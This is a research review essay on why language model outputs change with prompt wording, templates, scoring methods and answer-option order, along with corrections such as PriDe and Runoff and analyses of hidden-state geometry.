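The same change of method reduced the standard deviation for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 points to 1.8. Some of the large spreads measured with FormatSpread in the LLaMA-2 family may therefore also have come from scoring, though those measurements used different tasks and models without chat training.

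### Can the judge be trusted?

An LLM judge could make a model look more stable than it is by marking wrong answers correct. To check this, Hua and colleagues took 50 questions from each of six benchmarks and collected one model's answers under all 12 templates. They used Gemma-2's answers for the multiple-choice benchmarks and GPT-4.1-mini's for the others. Three undergraduates who didn't know the topic of the study each compared every answer with the correct one, producing 10,800 labels.

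The students' majority verdict agreed closely with the judge's. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.92 overall. It was lowest, at 0.67, on NarrativeQA, where judging short answers about stories is sometimes a matter of opinion. The students agreed with each other only slightly better there (0.69 on a similar measure).

Replacing the Gemini judge with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge barely changed the results for most models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it judged its own replies and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The replies were presumably the same, so most of the 2.0 points seems to have come from the judge.

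Judging is harder without a correct answer to compare against. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models chose the better of two responses, using two equivalent sets of instructions. Over 20 trials per question, the instructions led to the same majority choice on eight of ten questions for one judge and seven of ten for the other. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but a judge can clearly be sensitive to its own prompt. The prompt has much less room to affect the result when the judge only has to check "Fifty years" against a correct answer of "50 years".

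### Why averages hold steady while answers change

Hua and colleagues also used the students' labels for a stricter test of stability, checking whether the answers to each question were all correct or all incorrect across the 12 templates. This was true of 73% of the questions overall, 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA. They take these figures as further evidence that templates have little effect, but on GPQA at least one template changed the result for 24 of the 50 questions. The test also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, because the students marked only correctness.

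These numbers are easier to interpret alongside the disagreement between two templates. Hua and colleagues report a kappa (κ) that treats each template as a rater. If p is the share of correct answers, two randomly chosen templates disagree on a fraction (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p) of the questions. Since 2p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.5, the κ of 0.67 on GPQA means that two templates gave different results on at most 16% of the questions. The overall κ of 0.81 gives a maximum of 9%. With twelve templates instead of two, a question has many more chances to change at least once.

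The changes can cancel out, as they did in the earlier ten-question example, and leave average accuracy almost constant. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the results are unstable on 140 of them, the same share as in the ARC-Challenge sample. If each unstable question is like a coin toss under each template, about 70 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25) = 5.9 questions. Accuracy then has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, close to the 0.5 measured with the judge for Gemma-2. A template that made the model fail all 140 would lower accuracy by 7 points. The small standard deviation is therefore good evidence that no template was much worse than the rest, but weak evidence about whether a particular answer would change with the template.

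Some of the agreement figures need adjusting for difficulty. SimpleQA had the highest, at 88%, but Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini, which produced those answers, got only 16% of the questions right. Most of the agreement therefore probably comes from questions the model got wrong all 12 times. On the other hand, not every change was due to paraphrase. The MATH templates came with different solved examples, and some NarrativeQA templates described the story as a thriller or as coming from a distant world, regardless of what the story was.

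The templates also left the wording of the question unchanged. Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions and graded free-form answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a strict answer format cannot explain their results. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 38.3% on the original questions and 38.4% when they took the most common result across the wordings. Yet the original result differed from the most common one on 13.9% of questions, and 29.7% of questions had at least two different results. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt, which matter less than losing a correct answer, though a user would still notice them.

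I think Hua and colleagues are right about much of the variation in benchmark scores. But their conclusion doesn't extend to individual answers, which are what matter to someone who asks a question once.

### Prompts that never state the task

Experimenters can create sensitivity through their prompts as well as their scoring. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that many studies use prompts that don't describe the task. A prompt might contain a film review and a word such as "Sentiment:", without listing the permitted labels. A model may then continue the review instead of classifying it. In that case "positive" and "negative" both have tiny probabilities, and the difference between them is mostly noise.

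They tested five small models, each with and without instruction tuning, on seven tasks. For each task they compared ten minimal prompts, drawn mainly from earlier studies, with ten clear prompts that stated the task and the labels. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% on average across the minimal prompts and by 2–3% across the clear ones. On a news classification task, however, the clear prompts did worse than the minimal ones for every model. Adding a few solved examples and using the instruction-tuned models removed most of the remaining variation.

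This is partly a criticism of scoring, since comparing tiny probabilities turned vague prompts into unstable results. But the vagueness is a problem in itself, because a person given the review and the word "Sentiment:" might also be unsure what to write.

### When losing the format is a real failure

A judge that scores only content will not penalize a reply for being in the wrong format. Testers often want this, but some users also need the format to be right.

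Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five compact models on 150 requests from four types of task, with five rewordings of each. When the original request asked for a bare label or a single choice, the rewordings often led the models to reply in conversational prose, even at temperature 0. Only about 22% of the replies to these rewordings contained the correct label as a whole word anywhere in the text. Liu and Meng say that the other 78% or so left the set of possible answers entirely, but this leaves no room for replies that gave a wrong label in the right format, so the 78% may include some ordinary mistakes. Prose was also a reasonable response if a rewording no longer asked for a bare label.

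Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, avoid this ambiguity. They asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result as JSON, a text format that programs can read. The original prompt and its three paraphrases all stated the same format rules. Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category under the original and each paraphrase about 94–95% of the time. But the share of its replies that contained readable JSON was 98.6% with the original prompt and 31.2%, 30.9% and 97.9% with the paraphrases. In one reply, the model correctly labelled a story about golf's Ryder Cup as "Sports" but left out the square brackets around a list, which made the JSON unreadable.

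Chance doesn't explain the drop. When Maiti and Chowdhury ran the original prompt three times, Qwen returned readable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the items. Mistral-7B stayed between 96% and 98% under every wording, so not all models of this size had the problem.

Whether such a failure matters depends on what will read the reply. A person who wanted one word and gets "This story is about sports" loses a second or two. A program that expects JSON may stop working, even if the model chose the right category. It also depends on how the program reads the reply. With the original prompt, nearly all of Qwen's replies contained readable JSON, but only 13.6% contained nothing else, as the instructions required. Software that searches the reply for a JSON object would accept almost all of them, while software that tries to read the whole reply as JSON would reject most. Searching would not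 repair the missing brackets, however.

For some tasks, the format can't be separated from the answer. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) examines models that translate mathematical statements into code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The models' results were consistent across rewordings of a statement only 19–56% of the time, depending on the model. The failures came mostly from syntax errors or invented names missing from Lean's mathematical library, and seldom from differences in how the models interpreted the mathematics. An LLM judge might recognise the code's intended meaning, but Lean would still reject it.

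## Why does the order of answer options matter?

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer, even though the question's meaning stays the same. Early studies attributed this to uncertainty, position bias (a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list) and label bias (a tendency to choose an option because of its label, such as "A"). Later experiments support a role for all three, but they also found changes that a simple preference for a position or label doesn't seem to explain.

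### Uncertainty and position

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of questions. They used the answer key to look for the option order that helped the model most on each question and the one that hurt it most. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the original orders, 97.3% with the most helpful ones and 84.2% with the most harmful. InstructGPT scored 64.0%, 98.7% and 24.6%, respectively.

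The 74-point gap for InstructGPT is the share of questions that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. A question counts as right in the best case if the model answers it correctly in at least one order, and in the worst case only if it does so in every order. The gap doesn't measure how much a single shuffle would change the model's score.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that these changes happen when the model is unsure which of its top few options is correct and a position bias decides between them. For example, one question asked what most items in shops are, even when on sale, and the models' top choices were "overpriced" and "expensive". When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. The paper doesn't give the same figure for questions with stable answers, which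 makes this one harder to interpret.

The evidence for position bias was weaker. Removing all but the top two options hardly changed accuracy, but there was little reason to expect a change because the model had already rated the removed options as less likely. The more informative result is that the two models favoured opposite orders. With five options, GPT-4 was most likely to choose its top option over the runner-up when the top option was at A and the runner-up at E, while InstructGPT was most likely to do so with those positions reversed.

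Ok and colleagues have since found better evidence about uncertainty, using 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. Within a benchmark, reordering the options changed answers mostly on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. In a random pair of one question whose answer changed and one whose answer stayed the same, the question with the changed answer had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. The pattern also held, more weakly, among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so it doesn't just reflect accuracy.

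### The letter or the place?

In an ordinary list the first option is always A, so a model that favours A might like the letter or the place. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate the two. They first moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same letter, which gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Original | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
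|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B (instruction-tuned) | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA-30B beats GPT-3.5 when the correct answer is always A and loses to it by 20 points when the correct answer is always D. Most of these scores come from the probabilities that models assign to the option letters, a method that can exaggerate instability. Wang and colleagues noted that early work on option order had evaluated models almost entirely by this first token rather than by the answers they write.

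Zheng and colleagues tested whether models favour certain letters or certain positions. They measured bias with RStd, which groups questions by the letter of the correct answer and takes the standard deviation of the groups' accuracies. They scrambled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. If GPT-3.5 had favoured a position, this would have spread the advantage over all the letters and lowered RStd, but it only fell from 5.5 to 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, RStd fell to 1.0. They concluded that a preference for certain letters was the main cause of the bias, and criticised Pezeshkpour and Hruschka for not running such a test. In the same study, however, LLaMA-30B still had a pronounced bias without letters, and the bias of two Llama-2 models rose slightly on some benchmarks.

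In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) objected that this kind of shuffling can't separate the two biases. When they shuffled options together with their letters for 11 open models, RStd rose for some and fell for others, with no clear pattern. They then replaced A to D with rare symbols that have no natural order, such as "§" and "œ". The models still favoured some symbols or positions, and shuffling changed the bias unpredictably. Alzahrani and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't measure how much each bias contributes.

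*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a cleaner design. One condition kept the options in order but lettered them from D to A. Another reversed the list, with each option keeping its original letter. D comes first in both lists, so they look equally odd and the comparison is fair. Gemini Pro changed 19% of its MMLU answers when only the letters moved and 32% when only the positions did. For Gemini Pro, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, position mattered more than letter in 17 of 18 comparisons, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues concluded. Results for Llama 2 were mixed.

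Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, also found a preference tied to position. On questions from Ukraine's examination for judges, models avoided the first option about as much when its label was a Cyrillic letter or a digit. Such a preference can also make a model seem knowledgeable. With the question hidden, Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92% of items and scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected from guessing, because A was the correct answer more often than any other letter. Putting the correct option in each position in turn removes this advantage, because a model that ignores the content must then average exactly 25%.

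### PriDe: dividing out the preference

Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, doesn't need to settle this dispute. It treats any preference for a letter, or for the place that goes with it, as a single quantity called the prior. It assumes that the probability of letter i is

P(i) = L(i) × C(option at i) / Z

where L(i) is the prior for letter i, C is how plausible the model finds the option's content, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. L and C must not depend on the order of the options.

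To estimate L, the tester asks the same question in all n rotations, so that every option appears once at every letter. Taking logarithms and adding up the results for letter i gives

Σ log P(i) = n log L(i) + Σ log C(j) − Σ log Z

where the first and last sums run over the rotations and the middle one over the options. The last two terms are the same for every letter. L(i) is therefore proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities that letter i received, and no answer key is necessary.

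Suppose a question has two options, copper and zinc. With copper at A, the model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. With zinc at A, it gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. It answers A both times, so its choice changes from copper to zinc. The geometric means across the two orders are 0.849 for A and 0.141 for B, so the model's prior favors A by 6 to 1. Dividing A's probability by 6 leaves 0.15 for copper and 0.10 for zinc in the first order, and 0.20 for copper and 0.133 for zinc in the second, so copper wins both times by 1.5 to 1.

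The formula also shows that bias is more likely to change an answer when the model is uncertain. A 6-to-1 preference for a letter can overturn a 1.5-to-1 preference for copper, but not a 10-to-1 preference. Consistent with this, PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, usually to one of its original top two choices.

Running every question in every rotation takes a lot of compute, so PriDe estimates the prior on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and averages it. It then runs each remaining question once and divides the model's option probabilities by the average prior. The correction is less accurate for questions whose own prior differs from the average.

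### One question in four orders

Ok and colleagues give an example in which a model follows the letter every time. Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical. It answered A in all four rotations, so it was right in the original order, with "heat" at A, and wrong in the other three:

| Position of "heat" | Option at A | Probability of "heat" | Probability of A |
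|---|---|---|---|
| B | electrical | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| C | solar | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| D | light | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The two probabilities in each row are close, but they add up to 1.00, which leaves almost nothing for the other two options. "Electrical" received 0.56 at A and no more than about 0.01 after it moved to B. For PriDe's formula to fit these numbers, A's prior would have to be at least 50 times that of any other letter, and the model would have to rate "heat" at least 30 times as plausible as any other option. On this reading, Phi-3-mini strongly favored "heat" as the answer to the radiator question, but its preference for the letter A was even stronger. A small gap between two probabilities therefore doesn't always mean that the model is unsure about the content.

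The example also shows how an average prior can fail. Suppose the sampled questions gave A a prior of only 2 to 1. Dividing by that prior would turn 0.56 against 0.44 into 0.28 against 0.44, and "heat" would win the first two rows. In the third, 0.68 against 0.32 would become 0.34 against 0.32, so "light" would win and the answer would still depend on the order.

This seems to happen often. Ok and colleagues separate two quantities that a single bias score combines. The flip rate is the share of answers that change when the options are reordered, and the skew is how unevenly those changing answers fall on the letters. Over a full set of rotations, a stable answer lands once on every letter, so only changing answers can make the totals uneven. The unevenness of all the answers is therefore exactly the flip rate times the skew. On average, PriDe lowered the skew by about a third but left the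 flip rate unchanged, because nearly as many answers became unstable as became stable.

RStd can also fall without any correction while the flip rate barely changes. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), prompting a Llama model for reasoning lowered its RStd from 5.56 to 0.81, but its flip rate only from 54.7% to 53.3%. The model's answers still changed on over half the questions, but no longer in a consistent direction.

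To lower the flip rate, a tester can combine answers from several orders. Wei and colleagues multiplied each option's probability under one order by its probability under the reverse order. In Ok and colleagues' tests, this method removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points. Researchers use a related method, averaging over both orders, when they estimate preferences, which have no correct answer.

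### Moving the options nobody would choose

In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) studied models that return a probability for every option in a single pass, without reasoning in text first. Developers use such models for quick decisions, such as which tool an AI agent should call. The list of options can be long, and longer lists made answers more sensitive to order. When Qwen3-8B sorted bank customers' messages by intent, shuffling the options changed 4.7% of its answers with two options and 17.0% with twenty.

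Huang and colleagues also measured certainty in a way that order couldn't affect, by asking about each option separately as a yes-or-no question. They converted the replies into a probability for each option. When the top option's probability was below 0.8, shuffling the options changed over a third of Qwen's answers, compared with 7% when it was at least 0.999. However, when the model saw the full list of options, its stated confidence was high throughout, so it would have been little help in identifying the answers that a shuffle might change.

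They then ran a test with 20 options. They used the yes-or-no questions to identify three leading candidates and shuffled either those three or the other 17, keeping the remaining options' positions and letters unchanged.

| Options that moved | Qwen3-8B: answers changed | Gemma 4 12B: answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The three candidates | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| The other 17 | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| All 20 | 17.8% | 11.0% |

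Moving the options that the model ruled out had about as much effect as moving the candidates themselves. Under PriDe's formula, moving only the ruled-out options shouldn't switch the answer from one candidate to another. Both candidates keep their letters and contents, so the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same. If the answer does switch, either the preference for a letter or the plausibility of an option must depend on the surrounding list.

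Ordinary position bias may be a simpler explanation for some of these changes. Options ruled out by a yes-or-no question sometimes still won in the full list. When all 20 options moved, 18–47% of the changes, depending on the model and dataset, were between a candidate and an option outside the top three. Position bias could make such an option win when it lands in a favoured place, but it can't explain a switch between two candidates that never moved.

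### Runoff

Huang and colleagues' remedy, Runoff, leaves the unlikely options out of the comparison. It has two stages:

1. The model judges each option alone. Runoff subtracts the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes" and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. It keeps the smallest group of top options that holds at least 99% of the total and has at least three members.
2. Runoff ranks the survivors by these probabilities and lists them in every rotation of that ranking. For a ranking of a, b, c, the lists are a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. It averages each option's log-probability over the lists and picks the highest.

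The original order isn't used in the calculation, so it can't affect the result. The method also takes little compute for long lists. With 20 options and four survivors, the model reads 20 + 4² = 36 options, compared with 20² = 400 when averaging over every rotation of the full list.

A flip rate of zero means little by itself. Sorting the options alphabetically before every request would also produce it, but the model's position bias would then always favour the option that came first alphabetically. Huang and colleagues tested a similar shortcut, listing the surviving options once in ranked order. Its average accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 69.0% for the full method.

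Runoff was otherwise about as accurate as the alternatives. Across five datasets, Qwen3-8B scored 63.5% with a single list, 66.8% when averaged over all rotations and 65.8% with Runoff. Gemma 4 12B scored 73.0%, 73.8% and 72.2%, so its gain in stability came with slightly lower accuracy. Runoff did worst on questions that require reasoning, because the first stage more often eliminated the correct answer.

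Shuffling the options changed an average of 13.2% of GPT-6 Luna's single-list answers and none of its Runoff answers. Huang and colleagues report that the model answered repeated requests identically, so chance doesn't explain the 13.2%. Ok and colleagues found Luna much less consistent on repeated requests, probably because they collected one-letter replies, which involve sampling, while Huang and colleagues used probabilities. Two other closed models gave slightly different probabilities for identical requests, and about 1% of their Runoff answers still changed after a shuffle.

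### Law school questions

The most stable results come from models that reason at length before answering. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, each with five options, and shuffled the options once. Six of the models were at or near the frontier in 2025, and the other two were small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The table gives four of the eight:

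| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 |
| R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 |

Shuffling the answer options changed whether the answer was correct on 0.5–6.2% of questions for the six larger models and on 25–30% for the small ones. These percentages leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which probably matter most for the small models. Shuffling had no statistically significant effect on any model's overall accuracy.

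Ku argues that the changes in the small models were random rather than driven by position, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. But a strong position bias could produce the same balance. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, a shuffle moves about as many into a favoured position as out of it. For example, a model that always answered A would show no change in accuracy. Better evidence against a position bias is that all the models chose the five letters about equally often.

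Ku's repeated runs help estimate how much of the change was chance. Each model answered every question five times in the original order. For the two small models, the first answer and the majority answer differed in correctness on about 15% and 14% of questions. Two single runs should differ roughly one and a half to two times as often, because a majority is steadier than a single run. That implies a difference of about 21–30% without shuffling, which covers the 25–30% that Ku measured after a shuffle. The order of the options may therefore have had little effect even on the small models.

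This fits the idea that uncertainty largely determines how many answers change. The small models were unsure of many answers, and these changed whether or not the options moved. GPT-5 was stable partly because it was right on nearly every question, which left little room for change, but it was also stable on the ten or so questions it got wrong in both orders. The LSAT results don't support the other half of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture, since uncertain models showed no common preference for a position. Preferences that differ from question to question could still have cancelled out.

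The study doesn't prove that uncertainty is the cause, because the large and small models differ in many other ways. Size alone seems to matter. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models up to DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2, found pronounced position bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English. Training a model specifically to make choices doesn't remove the problem. In *Maya a1* (2026), Laya, a small model trained this way, changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions when the options were reordered.

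Reasoning before answering may explain part of GPT-5's stability. The newer GPT-6 Luna, answering in a single pass, changed 27.7% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. But the two models also answered different questions, and *A, B, C, or Stable?* found that reasoning didn't reliably lower flip rates. Ku switched off reasoning in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their accuracy by 3.4 and 2.5 points, but compared only accuracy in that condition. A more direct test would shuffle the options with reasoning on and off, using the same model and the same questions.

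## What happens inside a model when a prompt is reworded?

Rewording a question changes the tokens a language model receives, and therefore its hidden states. The answer stays the same if these states converge in later layers, or if the remaining difference doesn't affect the output. Studies suggest that middle layers represent much of a text's meaning independently of its wording, but also keep a lot of information about its form.

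### A bound on the difference

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat everything above a chosen layer as a mathematical function. Its input is a hidden state h, and its output is the log-probability of the correct answer. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states for two wordings, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the function by a straight line:

log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

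Here g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log-probability changes with each number in h₀. The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so, as far as the approximation holds,

|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the right-hand side is close to zero, the two wordings must give the correct answer nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu measured both terms in 11 open models, using the 12 templates from Zhuo and colleagues. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between hidden states rose from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the gradient and the distance still grew. For comparison, they trained an image classifier, ResNet-101, and it moved pictures of the same class closer together over the first three of its four stages. They conclude that language models spread apart prompts with the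 same meaning instead of clustering them, and that this makes the models sensitive to wording.

They also compared different edits to open-ended requests. Typos generally moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation and capital letters, and then by replacing one to three words with synonyms. This fits Tran's observation that a typo can split a familiar word into rare tokens.

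### Why a large bound proves little

A large upper bound allows a large difference but doesn't imply one. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the hidden states are 70 apart, the bound is 7, which would let one wording make the answer about 1,100 times as probable as the other. But if the hidden state moved at right angles to the gradient, the approximation would predict no change. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to the gradient, and a move of the same length in a typical random direction would change the log-probability by only about 0.13.

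The approximation can also underestimate the effect of a rewording, because it is linear and therefore reliable only for small changes. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and the correct one leads by 5 logits, which gives it a probability of 99.3%. The gradient of its log-probability with respect to this lead is only 0.0067. If a rewording lowers the lead by 10, the formula gives a maximum change of 0.067 in the log-probability, but the actual change is 5. Liu and Chu acknowledge that their linear approximation may introduce errors.

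The distance of 70 is also hard to interpret. Each layer of these models adds its output to the hidden state, so hidden states may get longer with depth. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.9 are 4.5 apart if both have length 10, and 67 apart if both have length 150. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1, which limits the distance between them to 2, so those distances can't be compared with 70. But longer vectors alone wouldn't explain the growth of the bound, because stretching the hidden states shrinks the gradient by the same factor.

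A more basic problem with the growth of the bound is that the difference in final log-probability for any pair of prompts is one number, whichever layer supplies the hidden states. If the bound held at every layer, its lowest value would be the most informative, and higher values in later layers would add nothing. The formula appears to use the hidden state at the last position. In early layers, this state contains little beyond the last token, which is often the same in both templates. The bound may grow just because later layers add information from the rest of the prompt.

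Liu and Chu find that, within a model family, models with a higher average bound have a higher PromptSensiScore. But they tested only two or three models per family, none with more than 4 billion parameters.

They also report that in all but two of the models, the template explains more of the variation in the answer's logit than the question does. This doesn't necessarily mean that the template changes the model's answer, because a template that ends in "Answer:" can raise the logits of A, B, C and D together without changing which is highest.

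### Setting the distance to zero

To test whether distance causes sensitivity, Liu and Chu ran one wording through a model, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from the other wording, and then ran the remaining layers. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without the replacement, meaning that one wording typically made the correct answer about 12 times as probable as the other. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the model, to 1.06 at the halfway point, and to 0.73 (a factor of about two) at three quarters. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

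Some of this reduction is inevitable. Replacing every token's hidden state would have made the two runs identical from that layer on, with zero difference, so Liu and Chu presumably replaced only the last token's. Replacing that one after the final layer would also give zero, because the model predicts the next token from it alone. The experiment confirms that this hidden state carries much of the effect of the wording. It doesn't show that distance matters more than direction, since copying the state removes differences in both. Moving the state equally far in various directions would test this better.

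### Do the middle layers represent meaning?

The distance between two wordings has to be judged against the distance between unrelated texts. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, made this comparison in the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They had ChatGPT paraphrase sentences such as "We must carefully observe the rules". For each sentence, they found its nearest neighbour among the other originals, then checked how near the two corresponding paraphrases were to each other. The score is 1 if nearest neighbours always match, and it was 0 for sentences paired at random.

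The similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B gave similar results. Acevedo and colleagues also averaged the hidden states of each sentence's translations into six other languages. When they removed the part of the English vectors that pointed along this average, the similarity between English paraphrases fell sharply, so some of what the paraphrases shared did not depend on language.

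*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that equivalent inputs in different languages have similar hidden states in intermediate layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that translated pairs are more alike in those layers than unrelated pairs. The layer with the greatest similarity varies. In *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025), questions were most similar to their English versions about a third of the way through Llama-3.1-8B.

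The drop at the end makes sense because training optimises the last layer's hidden state to predict the next token, as *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) points out. Texts with different meanings can have similar continuations. For example, the next word may be "done" both in a sentence about a merger and in one about an operation.

*TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) found the same rise and fall with program code after changing the spacing or the style of variable names without changing what the program does. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after a change started near 0, rose in the middle layers and dropped in the last layer. For two spacing changes, the similarity stayed low in the middle layers. One of these, writing "( )" instead of "()", was also among the changes that most often switched a result between right and wrong. But "( )" is about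 700 times rarer than "()" in Java code on GitHub, so its rarity in training could explain both the low similarity and the switched results.

### Grouped by template

In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) got a very different result with small models, whose hidden states were grouped by prompt template much more than by content. They described situations in a text game about household tasks using four templates, which listed the goal, the surroundings and the possible actions in different formats. The hidden states for different situations in the same template had an average cosine similarity of about 0.99, compared with 0.38–0.55, depending on the model, for the same situation in two different templates.

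This seems to contradict Acevedo and colleagues, but the two measures treat formatting differently. If each template added its own fixed vector to the hidden state of every prompt, the cosine between templates could be low, yet every prompt would keep the same neighbours and the neighbour score would still be 1. A hidden state can contain a large part that depends on the template and a smaller part that depends on the meaning. Acevedo and colleagues found signs of such a mixture, since unrelated sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech also had similar neighbours at every layer. Model size may matter too, because the models that Aissi and colleagues examined in this way had at most 1.3 billion parameters.

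Aissi and colleagues' results also suggest that distance alone doesn't make a model sensitive. After reinforcement learning with one template, the smallest model's success rate depended strongly on the template. After training with all four, the differences between templates were no longer statistically detectable, although the cosine between templates had hardly changed (0.37, compared with 0.38). The model had learned to behave similarly across templates even though their hidden states were still far apart. It did less well on an unseen fifth template. A separate remedy is to train with a loss that pulls the hidden states together.

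### Same words, different meaning

Paraphrases usually share a topic and many words, so their hidden states could be similar without representing exactly the same meaning. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, largely controlled for this overlap by using both paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs in which the two sentences had nearly the same words. For example, "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" would be a non-paraphrase pair.

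When Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models read two sentences separately, simple comparisons of the final token's hidden states barely distinguished paraphrases from non-paraphrases. A linear classifier trained on both hidden states did no better, scoring a paraphrase above a non-paraphrase about half the time, as expected by chance. When a model read both sentences in one prompt, a similar classifier was right 90–96% of the time. A more complex classifier trained on 49,000 pairs recovered part of this information from the separate states. But a model answering a question normally sees only one wording, so it can't compare the two within a prompt.

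*Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) reports that a question's hidden states were closer to those of its paraphrases than to those of questions that shared more words with it but asked about a different person or thing. This conflicts with Deng less than it appears to, because a different name is a new token that can change the hidden state directly, while Deng's harder pairs can differ only in how the same words relate to each other.

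### Interactions between words

Qin and colleagues study prompt sensitivity by breaking down a model's output into the effects of combinations of words. They call these effects interactions. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. Suppose the log-odds of the answer "beginner" are 0 with both words masked, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible and 2.0 with both. The interaction between them is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7. The general formula is

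I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′)

where the sum runs over every subset S′ of the words in S, and v(S′) is the output with only those words visible.

In one example, a model had to say which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its reply from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

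To score a model, Qin and colleagues take each strong interaction, divide its change between two templates by its average size, and average the results. The maximum score is 2, and the 50 open models tested ranged from 1.27 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) to 1.75 (Mistral-7B). A model would score 1.27 if every interaction kept its sign but changed by a factor of about 4.5. Even when the answer stayed the same, most strong interactions changed sign or at least doubled or halved. Models with lower scores gave more consistent answers, which suggests that the measure is relevant.

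Besides larger size, three factors were associated with lower sensitivity. Instruction-tuned models were nearly always less sensitive than their base versions. Adding few-shot examples also reduced sensitivity, with most of the reduction coming from the first example. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. This held even when both used similar numbers of parameters per token. Qin and colleagues suggest that a small change in the prompt may send tokens to different parts of a mixture-of-experts model.

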